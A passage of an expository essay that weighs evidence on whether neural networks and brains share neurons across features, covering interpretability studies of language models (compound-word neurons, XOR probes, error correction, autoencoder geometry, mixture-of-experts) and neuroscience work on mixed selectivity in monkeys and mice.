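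### Neurons that respond to compound words

Language models often receive a phrase such as "social security" as two separate tokens, although it means something different from its parts. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that detect such phrases in seven language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons processes each token separately. When the model reaches "security", attention can supply the information that the previous token was "social", and a neuron can respond to the combination.

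The researchers chose 21 two-word phrases. For each one, they collected 2,000 short passages that ended with the phrase, 4,000 that ended with its first word and a different second word, and 4,000 that ended with its second word after a different first word. A neuron that detects only one of the words, such as "security", therefore fails to distinguish the phrase from the other passages. Many individual neurons distinguished it almost perfectly.

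Gurnee and colleagues tested the same neurons on a much wider range of text and found that they also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and to "International Coven", the start of "International Covenant". Across 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to part of German words that begin with "Schönhe", so someone who looked only at those responses would have thought it was a detector of German words.

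Several such neurons together detect a phrase more reliably than one does. Three neurons in the same layer responded to "social security" but mostly not to phrases with only one of the two words. Each responded more strongly to some unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. If each neuron responded to 1 percent of unrelated phrases, independently of the others, only one unrelated phrase in a million would activate all three.

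This looks very much like the theory's shared ANDs. The output depends on two inputs together, each neuron helps compute many conjunctions, and a readout adds up a few neurons' activations to recover one of them. Phrases are unusually easy to compute this way because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token. Two of these conjunctions are therefore never true at once, and the readout only has to avoid firing when its phrase is absent.

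### Could chance produce such neurons?

A random layer could contain neurons that pass a similar test. Suppose that each word has its own input to a layer of 8,192 neurons with random weights, the same width as a layer in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. A neuron responds more strongly to "social security" than to 95 percent of the phrases that share one of its words if its weight for "social" is in the top 5 percent of its weights for first words and its weight for "security" is in the top 5 percent of its weights for second words. One neuron in 400 meets both conditions, so the layer contains about 20 of them. Each of these neurons also has large weights for hundreds of other words and will respond to many phrases made from those words.

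Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations by random matrices and compared the 50 best neurons with the 50 best directions in the mixed activations. The neurons were better, which shows that information about phrases lines up with individual neurons. But the matrices mixed the activations of trained neurons, so the comparison doesn't show how neurons with untrained weights would perform. The 20 lucky neurons in the random layer would probably also beat random mixtures of all 8,192 neurons.

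The weights give better evidence that training shaped these layers. An idealised model of phrase detection predicts large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive until several of its inputs are active. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the early layers, and estimated that the first quarter of layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest. Biases usually start at or near zero, so initialisation cannot explain the pattern. But negative biases aren't specific to shared neurons: a dedicated AND gate has a bias of −1, and the dedicated neurons that Jermyn and colleagues trained also had moderately negative biases.

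The same models also contain neurons that seem to be dedicated. One responds to French text, and others respond to Go code or patent documents. In the smallest model, fixing the French neuron's output at 0 raised the loss on French text by 8 percent on average, with little effect on other text. In the largest model, the rise was only 0.2 percent. Gurnee and colleagues had expected to find dedicated neurons for such features, because these features matter for every token in a passage and do not exclude each other as neatly as phrases do. The adaptive account predicts roughly this pattern, in which important features have their own neurons and rare, mutually exclusive features share them. The support is modest, because a neuron that looks dedicated may also respond to rare features that nobody has checked for. Frequent features also change the weights more often, which could give them their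 own neurons even if the arrangement had no benefit.

Ablating the French neuron shows that the model uses its feature, but this is a single feature on an apparently dedicated neuron. For the compound words, the activations identify each phrase well, which shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. To show use, an ablation would have to remove the "social security" signal from the sum of its neurons, leave the signals for "social" and "security" intact, and change predictions that depend on the phrase.

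### More functions than neurons?

Gurnee and colleagues note that demonstrating superposition conclusively requires identifying more features than neurons. Their 21 phrases are far too few, since a layer of 8,192 neurons could have 390 dedicated neurons for each phrase.

They argue that the full number must be much larger, because text contains a great many phrases and facts that a model would benefit from recognising. GPT-3 has about five million neurons, and they think it likely that it knows about more people than that. Most names span several tokens, so recognising one requires combining those tokens nonlinearly. The argument is plausible, but they count functions and neurons across the whole model. A layer computes in superposition only if it computes more functions than it has neurons, and different layers may recognise different names. A model might also respond sensibly to many names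 without a separate function for each, for instance by guessing a nationality from a surname.

The number of directions a sparse autoencoder finds in a layer is a poor estimate of how many functions the layer computes. Autoencoders often return many more directions than the layer has dimensions, but researchers choose how many to look for. Ait Hou and Hwa found that between 18 and 36 percent of the directions active on words with several meanings did not distinguish the meanings. One direction, in an autoencoder for GPT-2, responded to 232 such words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and was active on 47.5 percent of inputs, but it was automatically labelled as responding to intensifying adjectives and adverbs. An autoencoder with four times as many directions had nearly the same proportion of blended meanings. Shi and colleagues also report that autoencoders whose directions barely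 move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### XORs that no task seems to need

Phrases are useful to a language model, so one would expect training to favour detecting them. In the post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Samuel Marks looked at combinations of features with no apparent use. The dataset contained true and false statements about cities, such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar", half beginning with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Three features varied independently: whether the statement began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks fitted linear probes to LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the full stop ending each statement, using 80 percent of the examples.

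The probes classified the XORs of these features with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on the remaining examples, even "Alice or not, but not both", which seems useless for predicting text. The result also held for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". Marks had run the experiments expecting to prove a colleague wrong.

XOR is a stricter test of computation than AND in such an experiment because separating "exactly one" from "neither" and "both" requires a nonlinear operation, while a flat boundary on x₁ + x₂ is enough to separate "both" from the other three cases. A probe that computes OR instead of XOR still gets three of the four cases right, so only a score above 75 percent is evidence of XOR. An accurate XOR readout, combined with the two features, also gives the exact value of their AND.

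The result was different in an untrained control, for which Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameters. Shuffling keeps the weights' overall sizes but destroys the arrangement learned in training. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled model, since these depend only on which tokens are present, but probes for the XOR of the two did not exceed 75 percent accuracy. Missing input features therefore cannot explain the XOR failure, though they might explain a similar failure for more abstract properties.

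One likely reason this result differs from the theorem that a wide random layer makes every AND readable is that each feature affects the neurons more weakly here. In the theorem, only a few features are active and each makes up a large part of a neuron's input. At the end of a sentence, "Alice" is a distant token among many others. If two features each shift a smooth neuron's input by a tenth of its usual size, their joint effect is only about a hundredth, and a probe may not detect it among other variation. A commenter's experiment fits this explanation. In random networks of ten ReLU blocks, XORs were not readable from ordinary inputs, but they became readable when the input contained many copies of each feature.

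The control shows that training made these XORs more readable. It doesn't show that training favoured them, because an XOR may become readable as a side effect of other changes. Another commenter suggested how this could happen in a model that computes many things with shared parts. Suppose a neuron helps to detect x₁, and x₂ happens to inhibit it. The neuron computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

which equals 1 only when x₁ is active alone. The XOR is then x₂ − x₁ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂), a weighted sum of things that are already readable. Here interference creates the XOR, so finding it would be evidence that the features share neurons and no evidence about why they do.

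Marks preferred a related explanation, in which a probe adds up many useful features, each slightly correlated with a joint function of the two. A commenter pointed out that some of these XORs may be useful. Negation reverses whether a statement is true, so a model might often combine "not" with other features in this way. That would not explain why "true" and "banana" combine.

The finding may not be very general. One commenter tested the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews on another model. Probes for the separate features scored above 90 percent, but probes for the XOR scored at most 75 percent, though the commenter had low confidence in the result. Another commenter found that in Pythia-70M, probes for the XOR scored above 75 percent only in the last layer and only at one checkpoint, after 16,000 training steps. If interference between features reliably produced XORs, we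 would expect them to appear more often in such a small model, where neurons are scarcest.

There were also problems with the data. The two sets of statements contained 1,500 examples each, and each probe had to fit weights for 5,120 activations using 2,400 examples, so only accuracy on held-out examples is informative. The split between the two groups of examples had also introduced a dependence that pushed the accuracy of some probes of the shuffled model below 50 percent. Marks therefore repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs. The XORs in the trained model are still hard to dismiss, because an accident of the split can hardly produce near-perfect accuracy on held-out statements.

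These results show that the XOR is present in the activations and that the trained weights do better than shuffled ones. Nobody removed the XOR from the activations to see whether the model's output changed. Marks's plots suggest that the XOR is a minor part of the activations. "Not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third directions of greatest variation, while the XOR became visible only after the fifth.

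### Looking for error correction

Error correction would be better evidence of shared computation, because the theory requires it and a probe cannot create it. Deep networks that compute in superposition have to remove interference between layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested for this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* by disturbing a model's activations. If later layers remove interference but preserve features, a disturbance along one feature's direction should have more effect than an equally large one spread over several features.

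Researchers changed the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer of a transformer adds its output, early in the model, usually at layer 2. They then measured how much the stream changed at the second-to-last layer. They rotated the activation vector towards a chosen direction to keep its length constant. Small rotations have little effect, but at some larger angle the response rises past a threshold. This angle measures how well the model resists a disturbance in that direction.

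Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim derived most of the directions from matched sentences. For example, they found the gender direction by averaging the difference in activation between sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", using at least 30 pairs. They then rotated the activations towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two, starting each time from 30 short pieces of web text.

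Let u and v be the amounts of the two directions in a mixture that just reaches the threshold, and u₁ and v₂ the amounts needed when each direction is used alone. The researchers fitted the exponent p in

(u/u₁)ᵖ + (v/v₂)ᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, the boundary is an ellipse, and neither direction is special. If p is above 2, a mixture of the two has to go further than a single direction to have the same effect. Superposition requires a response that can single out more directions than the model has dimensions, which is possible with p above 2 but not with p = 2.

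In Google's Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.40 for wealth and gender. Across six models from different families, matched-sentence directions gave a p of about 2.3. Directions from a sparse autoencoder and directions found by searching for the largest downstream effect gave smaller values that were still above 2. For random directions and the main directions of variation in the activations, p was about 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that the result holds when the layers, the threshold and the measure of response are changed. In a toy model with known features and error correction, p was above 2 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated away from them.

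The effect is small in absolute terms. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to go further than a single direction by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). That is about 4.6 percent further when p is 2.3 and about 5.9 percent when p is 2.4. It would be 41 percent if the model responded only to the larger component. Language models therefore treat these mixtures slightly differently from pure features, but they are far from removing the interference completely. However, the matched-sentence directions are estimates, and errors in them would bring p closer to 2.

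A slight opposition between the effects of two directions could produce a similar number. If the response is quadratic, with no special directions, but the two downstream effects have a cosine of −0.09, an even mixture has to go about 4.8 percent further to produce the same response. Under this explanation, reversing one direction would make the cosine positive and push p below 2, whereas error correction should keep p above 2. This is a concern for a single pair like wealth and gender, but less so for an average over many pairs, where positive and negative cosines should roughly cancel.

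A more serious alternative is that thresholds alone produce the pattern, without superposition. Suppose two features each have their own dimension, and later neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) and ReLU(x₂ − 0.5). A disturbance of 0.6 along the first feature activates a neuron, but one of the same size spread evenly over both features adds only 0.42 to each and activates neither neuron. This network has dedicated neurons and no interference to remove, yet disturbances along a single feature have more effect than mixed ones.

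Storing features in superposition can also require error correction, because later layers have to ignore interference when they read features that overlap in the residual stream. A model that computes in superposition should have p above 2, but so could a model that only stores features that way or merely applies thresholds. The result is therefore weaker evidence for shared computation than its link to the theory might suggest.

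Because the method intervenes on the activations, it gives stronger evidence of use than a probe does. However, the features are single ones, such as gender or language, rather than conjunctions computed on shared neurons. The method also doesn't show dependence on a benefit, but training models of different widths could test for that. If the correction exists because features share neurons, p should fall towards 2 as neurons become plentiful, whereas ordinary thresholds should keep it above 2.

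### Does training leave a distinctive geometry?

If training favoured sharing, it might also have arranged the shared directions better than chance would. Borobia and colleagues tested this on trained language models by measuring the ratio of actual to minimum interference, as they had for their small networks. Random directions had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005, so a ratio close to 1 does not by itself show that training finds efficient arrangements, as some earlier work had assumed.

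The ratio depends only on how evenly the features share the available dimensions. Borobia and colleagues give each feature a leverage hᵢ between 0 and 1. The leverages add up to the number of dimensions d, and for F features the ratio is

R = d/(F(F − d)) · (Σᵢ 1/hᵢ − F).

R equals 1 exactly when all the leverages are the same. For example, if there are twice as many features as dimensions and each has a leverage of ½, R is 1. If half of them instead have a leverage of 0.6 and the other half 0.4, R rises to about 1.083, which means 8 percent more interference on average. Leverage plays much the same role as capacity does in the analysis of Scherlis and colleagues.

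The researchers then examined 40 released matrices of feature directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders trained on language models. All 40 had more interference than random matrices of the same shape, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018. They were also less reliable in the worst case. Once enough features are active, there is at least one feature that no linear readout with a threshold is guaranteed to recover. The released matrices reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than the random ones.

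The unevenness comes from something the language model learned, since fitting an autoencoder does not produce it by itself. When Borobia and colleagues applied the same autoencoder training recipe to a randomly initialised copy of the model, the ratios in all ten layers they compared were between 1.0038 and 1.0065.

Trained models thus differ from random ones, but in the opposite direction from what a simple efficiency argument predicts. This isn't necessarily evidence against the adaptive account, because spreading leverage evenly is best only if all features matter equally. In the capacity analysis, a network that minimises its loss gives more capacity to important features, and features in language differ greatly in importance. The unevenness could equally be a by-product of how often each feature occurs, or of groups of related features that point in similar directions. Telling these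 explanations apart would require knowing how much each feature contributes to the loss and checking whether leverage follows it.

The measurements also concern directions that an autoencoder found, not functions that the neurons compute. They show that training affects the geometry of those directions, but not that later layers benefit from it.

### Making neurons cheaper

None of these studies changes how much a model gains by sharing neurons. Mixture-of-experts models come closer to doing this because they offer more neurons for the same amount of computation. They divide a layer into separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that these models would have less superposition. On the adaptive account, a network has less to gain by making features share neurons when each neuron takes less computation.

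*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) reports results that agree with this prediction. Models that used a smaller fraction of their experts at a time had more neurons or directions that represented a single feature. The sparsity and importance of the features did not cause the sudden changes in arrangement that they cause in ordinary toy models, and the fraction of active experts predicted how a model represented its features better than either did. The researchers also suggest that models can have less sharing without performing worse.

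But the incidental account makes the same prediction. In the collision experiment of Lecomte and colleagues, 256 features in 256 neurons produced about 64 accidental pairs. If a router divides the features evenly among eight experts of 256 neurons each, each expert has 32 features and, by the collision formula, about one accidental pair. That makes about eight pairs in total, the same number as in an ordinary layer of 2,048 neurons. Sharing therefore falls by a factor of eight even though it never provided a benefit.

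Routing also changes what each neuron receives. Tokens that reach the same expert tend to have something in common, so an expert may have fewer unrelated features to mix. Chaudhari and colleagues found that experts became organised around coherent combinations of features when the starting weights were suitable. The path of training therefore matters here too, although that doesn't rule out a benefit.

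The comparison therefore only partly tests whether neuron sharing depends on a benefit. A sharper test would check whether sharing persists in experts that have more than enough neurons for all their features and functions. The study measures how features are represented, so even a clear result would not show whether storage or computation was responsible.

Splitting neurons changes less about the model. Suppose an experimenter replaces a neuron that has 20 nonzero input weights with two neurons, gives each ten of those weights, and continues training. The layer now has more neurons but the same number of nonzero input weights, as in the test motivated by the drawbacks of shared computation. The original neuron combined 190 pairs of inputs. The two new neurons combine 45 pairs each, or 90 in total, which removes more than half of the possible collisions.

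Splitting a neuron's weights by feature keeps the inputs to each conjunction together. A random split separates any given pair of inputs about 53 percent of the time, so it breaks many of the conjunctions the neuron computed. If random splits still gave most of the improvement after further training, the gain would come mainly from fewer collisions, and the exact assignment of features to neurons would matter less. This would resemble the 50-neuron network, where features shared neurons because sharing was beneficial, but chance largely determined which features shared a neuron.

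An improvement after splitting would show that interference had been hurting the model's performance. Both accounts allow for this, but on the adaptive account sharing also let the model fit in more features or functions, while on the incidental account it brought no benefit. Distinguishing them requires comparing the original model with one of the same width whose neurons are dedicated to fewer functions. If the original has the lower loss, the benefits of sharing outweighed the harm from interference at that width.

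Larger models may split a general feature into more specific ones, each with its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet. They found that some features did move to dedicated neurons in larger models. But the number of neurons a probe needed to detect compound words hardly changed, even though the layers grew from 2,048 neurons in the smallest model to 16,384 in the largest. If a fixed set of phrases shared neurons only for lack of room, we would expect that number to fall. However, larger models also learn rarer features, so the number of phrases to represent may have grown along with the layers.

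## Brains: the case for mixed responses as an aid to computation

Almost a decade before Elhage and colleagues trained their toy models, neuroscientists were arguing that neurons with mixed responses make computation easier. A neuron has mixed selectivity if its firing rate depends on more than one variable of a task, such as the picture a monkey saw and the rule it has to apply, and pure selectivity if its firing rate depends on only one. Mixed selectivity is common in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps animals follow rules and hold things in memory.

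### Linear and nonlinear mixing

Suppose a neuron fires 5 times a second at rest, 15 times when a sound is loud and 15 times when a light is bright. If it fires 25 times when both are present, the two effects add and the mixing is linear. At any other rate, the effect of the light depends on the sound and the mixing is nonlinear. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, attribute the computational benefit to nonlinear mixing.

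A downstream neuron that receives input only from two pure neurons, one for sound and one for light, cannot compute XOR. Suppose an animal has to press a lever when exactly one of the two signals is present. Let a be 1 when the sound is loud and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for the light. The downstream neuron fires when ua + vb is greater than some threshold c. For it to fire for either signal alone, u and v must both be greater than c, so u + v is greater than 2c. For it to stay silent when neither is present, c must be at least 0. But then u + v is also greater than c, so the neuron wrongly fires when both signals are present.

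Linearly mixed neurons don't help a linear readout compute the XOR of a and b, because their responses are only weighted sums of the two signals. Adding a single neuron that responds to the product ab, the AND of the signals, is enough, since XOR equals a + b − 2ab. When all responses are pure or linearly mixed, the four combinations of signals lie on a plane. With the nonlinear neuron, they form the corners of a tetrahedron, and a linear readout can divide them into two classes in all 16 possible ways, compared with 14 before.

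Dimensionality is the number of axes needed to specify the population's average responses to every condition of a task, plus one in Fusi and colleagues' count for the offset from the origin. For two variables with k values each, they calculate that pure neurons reach a dimensionality of at most 2k − 1, while nonlinearly mixed neurons can reach k², or 19 against 100 when k is ten. The number of classifications a linear readout can perform grows exponentially with dimensionality. To reach high dimensionality, nonlinear neurons must also respond to different combinations, because a thousand copies of the same neuron add only one dimension.

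### Monkeys that remember two pictures

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) tested this argument on recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different pictures from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember both and their order. In one version of the task, it then judged whether a new sequence matched. In the other, it had to look at the two pictures in the order they had appeared. The 12 possible sequences and two task versions make 24 conditions.

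With pure selectivity, the population's responses could have at most 8 dimensions: three for the first picture, three for the second, one for the version of the task and one for the offset. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to split 24 conditions into two groups. By a standard counting theorem, a linear readout of 8 dimensions can produce at most 4.7 percent of them. If readouts can produce all of them, the responses must have 24 dimensions.

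Rigotti and colleagues therefore estimated dimensionality by counting how many of these splits linear readouts could learn. A split counted only if the readout was accurate on trials it had not been fitted to. Otherwise, random variation between trials would move the average responses off any plane and make the dimensionality look maximal for every population.

The recorded neurons were too few and too noisy for reliable readouts, so the researchers enlarged the population by resampling. They derived extra neurons from each recorded one by relabelling the conditions, for example by treating its responses to picture A as responses to picture B. This assumes that for each recorded neuron, the brain has others that respond in the same way to different pictures. The dimensionality of the enlarged population came close to the maximum of 24.

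Relabelling can't turn a pure or linearly mixed neuron into a nonlinear one, so the result shows that the recorded neurons mixed the variables nonlinearly. But high dimensionality also requires diverse responses, and relabelling supplies some of that diversity. The figure near 24 is therefore an estimate for a larger population whose responses are as varied as the resampling assumes.

The monkeys' errors are evidence that the mixing matters for behaviour. Dimensionality collapsed when they made a mistake, and Rigotti and colleagues traced the collapse to the nonlinear part of the responses. Readouts could still identify both pictures accurately on those trials, which suggests that the monkeys had not failed to see or remember them. The responses lacked the combinations of this information that a simple readout needs.

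*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) reports a similar pattern in mice that had to turn left or right depending on the XOR of two visual cues. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, each cell carried 86 percent less information about the XOR on error trials than on correct ones. The mice took about as long on both kinds of trial, so a general loss of interest is a less likely explanation.

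Neither study manipulated the mixing, so some other lapse could have caused both the errors and the weaker combinations. Fusi and colleagues cite a drug experiment that comes a little closer to manipulating it. A moderate dose of amphetamine strengthened the separation of high-dimensional components in prefrontal activity, and higher doses reversed the effect. But amphetamine also has many other effects on the brain.

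### What mixing costs

A drawback of high dimensionality is that a population that separates similar inputs also separates noisy versions of the same input. Suppose each neuron applies a threshold to a random weighted sum and fires for half of all inputs. Two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 are a tenth as far apart, in squared distance, as two unrelated inputs. Each neuron responds differently to them with probability arccos(0.9)/π, or about 0.14, compared with 0.5 for unrelated inputs. By the same measure, their activity patterns are therefore 29 percent as far apart as those of unrelated inputs. This added separation is useful if the two inputs call for different responses, but harmful if one is just a noisy copy of the other.

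In *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off* (2013), Barak, Rigotti and Fusi analysed this conflict for neurons that mix their inputs through random connections. The balance depends on the fraction of inputs to which each neuron responds. The best fraction varies with the task, but it was close to one tenth in the realistic cases they examined. Very sparse responses can also fail because they give downstream neurons too little input to overcome background fluctuations. This happened in the simulated spiking networks of *Synaptic Plasticity and Connectivity Requirements to Produce Stimulus-Pair Specific Responses* (2011), where sparser connections left fewer but more selective active cells and made decisions unreliable.

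Some tasks don't need high dimensionality. Fusi and colleagues accept that when a response depends on a single variable, the best representation encodes only that variable.

Orhan and Ma (2014), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, raise a different objection. They ask how accurately an ideal observer could recover two stimuli from neurons that respond to a weighted average of both, as many neurons in the visual cortex do. In their simplest version, two neurons respond to stimuli s₁ and s₂ with

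r₁ = ws₁ + (1 − w)s₂ + noise,
r₂ = (1 − w)s₁ + ws₂ + noise.

If the noise in the two neurons is independent, solving these equations for s₁ multiplies the variance of the noise by

(w² + (1 − w)²)/(2w − 1)².

This factor is 1 without mixing, 1.9 at w = 0.8 and 13 at w = 0.6. At w = 0.5 both neurons carry the same average, so nothing can separate the stimuli. The loss comes entirely from overlap, since there are as many neurons as stimuli.

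In a more realistic model with thousands of neurons, Orhan and Ma found that full mixing reduced accuracy more than either halving the neurons' response strength or doubling their noise variance. For some pairs of similar stimuli, mixing reduced accuracy by several orders of magnitude. The loss of accuracy also grew as they increased the number of stimuli from two to six. They suggest that attention helps mainly by removing unwanted stimuli from the mixture.

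But mixing does not have to be harmful. Orhan and Ma show that, with independent noise, recovery is best when the two neurons are equally sensitive and their directions of greatest sensitivity are at right angles. One neuron can respond to (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and the other to (s₁ − s₂)/√2 with no loss, just as rotated features can share neurons without interference. Averaging with positive weights, which physiologists usually report, cannot meet this condition unless each neuron responds to only one stimulus. Letting the weights vary from neuron to neuron recovers some of the lost accuracy.

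These results are compatible with those of Rigotti and colleagues, because Orhan and Ma measure how well one can recover the original stimuli, whereas Rigotti and colleagues measure how many functions of those stimuli a simple readout can compute. Averaging does badly on both measures. It makes the stimuli harder to separate, and because it is additive across them, a linear readout can't compute their XOR. A defence of mixing as an aid to computation therefore has to specify the kind of mixing. Specifying that it is nonlinear isn't enough to answer Orhan and Ma's objection, because they found large losses for some nonlinear forms too.

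### Do random connections suffice?

Random connections can produce mixed selectivity even if neither evolution nor learning has favored it. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016) simulated networks of 1,000 units with fixed random connections and found that, for 99.9 percent of the units, the effect of one task variable depended on another. Like the random artificial networks that already contain ANDs, these simulations suggest that we should expect mixed neurons even in a network that has not been adjusted to its task.

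Real brains may use random wiring too. In the fruit fly, odour signals pass from clusters of nerve endings called glomeruli to Kenyon cells. Fusi and colleagues cite an analysis of these connections which suggests that random projections expand the dimensionality there. Even if no single connection in such a circuit is an adaptation, natural selection could have favoured a developmental rule that wires cells at random because the resulting mixtures help flies learn about odours. Random wiring may also be easier to grow, since it needs no instructions about which cell connects to which, so its presence alone does not show why it evolved.

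The best recent evidence on learning comes from Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*. They recorded two macaques from their first session with a new rule, whereas most recordings begin after an animal has mastered its task. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape, and the XOR of the two determined whether they got a reward. They only had to keep their eyes fixed on the screen. As they learned, they looked away early more often on trials that would bring no reward.

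The researchers recorded 376 neurons over about five weeks and divided the sessions into four stages. They described each neuron by how strongly it responded to colour, to shape and to the XOR. In the earliest stage, these values were statistically indistinguishable from a random mixture, and readouts could recover all three variables. By the last stage, colour and shape had become harder to read, while the XOR remained as readable as before. The width of the shapes, which never predicted the reward, also became harder to read. Dimensionality fell too. The team measured it as the average accuracy of readouts over all 35 ways to split eight conditions into two equal groups.

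The neurons' selectivity moved towards what Wójcik and colleagues call the minimal model, in which neurons respond strongly only to the XOR. They show mathematically that this arrangement solves the task with the least total firing. Artificial networks trained on the same task with a penalty on activity also converged on this arrangement. The monkeys' neurons may have changed because firing uses energy, though Wójcik and colleagues note that starting conditions or noise could lead to a similar result.

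An experiment with a new pair of colours had a similar outcome. Neurons at first responded mainly to whether the colours were new or familiar, then went through a stage of random mixing, and finally responded mostly to what the colour implied about the shapes. By the end, a readout fitted to one pair of colours also worked on the other. This analysis used activity from before the shape appeared, when the monkeys couldn't know whether a reward would follow, so the result cannot merely reflect anticipation of the reward. Such anticipation could explain part of the XOR signal in the original experiment.

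The neurons were thus randomly mixed before the monkeys learned the rule, and learning reduced the mixing. A benefit for this task cannot explain why the neurons were mixed to begin with. The mixing may still have helped the monkeys find the rule, in which case it was an exaptation for that rule, whatever evolution had selected it for. The study used only two monkeys. It sampled new neurons in each session, so it can compare populations at different times but cannot show how individual neurons changed.

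These findings seem to conflict with those of Rigotti and colleagues, who found neural responses of nearly maximal dimensionality in fully trained monkeys. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that differences in training explain this. Their monkeys were given one complete task from the start, and one of its features was never relevant. Other laboratories often build a task up from parts, or switch between rules so that a feature matters only some of the time. Switching between conflicting rules could make it useful for a population of neurons to keep many combinations of features readable. One could test this by training animals on the same colours and shapes with either one rule or several. If mixed responses persist because the animals need to compute many functions, they should persist only in the animals trained to switch between rules.

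### Expanding dimensions and sharing neurons

Nonlinear mixed selectivity expands a few variables into many dimensions of activity and requires enough neurons to hold them, whereas superposition packs many features into fewer dimensions than there are features. High dimensionality is therefore not evidence of superposition. In the monkey experiment, the 237 recorded neurons were more than enough to represent 24 dimensions.

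Maximal dimensionality doesn't require shared neurons. A population of 24 neurons would achieve it if each fired in exactly one of the 24 conditions. Neuroscientists would count each neuron as nonlinearly mixed, because its responses to the separate variables would not predict its response to the combination of pictures and task. Yet each would be dedicated to one function, like a neuron that computes a single AND. Comparing pure with mixed neurons therefore shows the benefit of computing conjunctions somewhere in the population, but not that computing them on shared neurons is better than giving each conjunction its own neuron.

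That benefit appears only when there are fewer neurons than functions, and mixing then has a limit that seldom matters in the neuroscience argument. The responses of ten neurons span at most ten dimensions, or eleven with the offset, so a linear readout can produce at most 34 percent of the ways to split 24 conditions into two groups, however the neurons mix their inputs. The universal AND construction computes more functions than it has neurons by assuming that small errors are acceptable and that few features are active at once. Tasks with a handful of variables, each of which has a value on every trial, don't test either assumption.

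Fusi and colleagues report an observation that bears more directly on whether neurons are in short supply. Training a monkey on a demanding task engages around 40 percent of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons. They argue that if every neuron could serve only one task, a monkey would run out of neurons after two or three tasks. Since monkeys learn more than that, neurons must serve several tasks. But a task may engage so many neurons only because random connections make most of them respond to almost anything. The 40 percent figure would then reflect how widespread mixed responses are, and a brain with dedicated neurons might need far fewer for each task. To decide whether brains share neurons because they are short of them, researchers would need to estimate how many separate functions an area has to provide across everything the animal can do, which they can't do from an experiment on a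 single task.
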